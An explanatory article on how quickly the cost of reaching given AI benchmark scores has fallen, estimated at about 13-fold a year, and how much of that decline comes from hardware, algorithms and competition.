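The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

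Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a sixth of that 13-fold annual decline on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.49 / ln 13 = 0.16). Without it, the cost would still have fallen 8.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by using only open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year. If that figure also applies to Roodman and Bye's tests, algorithms and hardware together explain a 4.5-fold annual fall, and the remaining factor of about three comes from competition and other causes.

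That division is rough. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that estimates of algorithmic progress can agree closely while describing different things, such as the compute needed to train a model and the price of running one. Estimates of the price decline also vary widely between tests. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

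The cost of reaching any one level of performance does not keep falling at the 13-fold rate. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until others catch up. By the later stage, hardware accounts for about a quarter of the decline, so the rate of hardware improvement matters more for older capabilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives another reason for the decline to slow: a model below some minimum size may be unable to do the task at all.

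These prices are also lower than the full cost of useful work, because companies may sell access at a loss, and a business that uses AI has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Forecasts based only on peak chip speed can underestimate how much work new hardware makes possible. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

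Even so, the hardware rate makes little difference to when an existing capability becomes affordable. Suppose an AI system can already do a job but costs 100 times too much. If its cost fell 13-fold a year, it would become affordable in 1.8 years, or 2.1 years if chips stopped improving. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would take three years, or four if chips stopped improving. If cheaper computing were the only source of savings, the wait would be 11 years with a doubling time of 1.7 years and 27 years with a doubling time of four.
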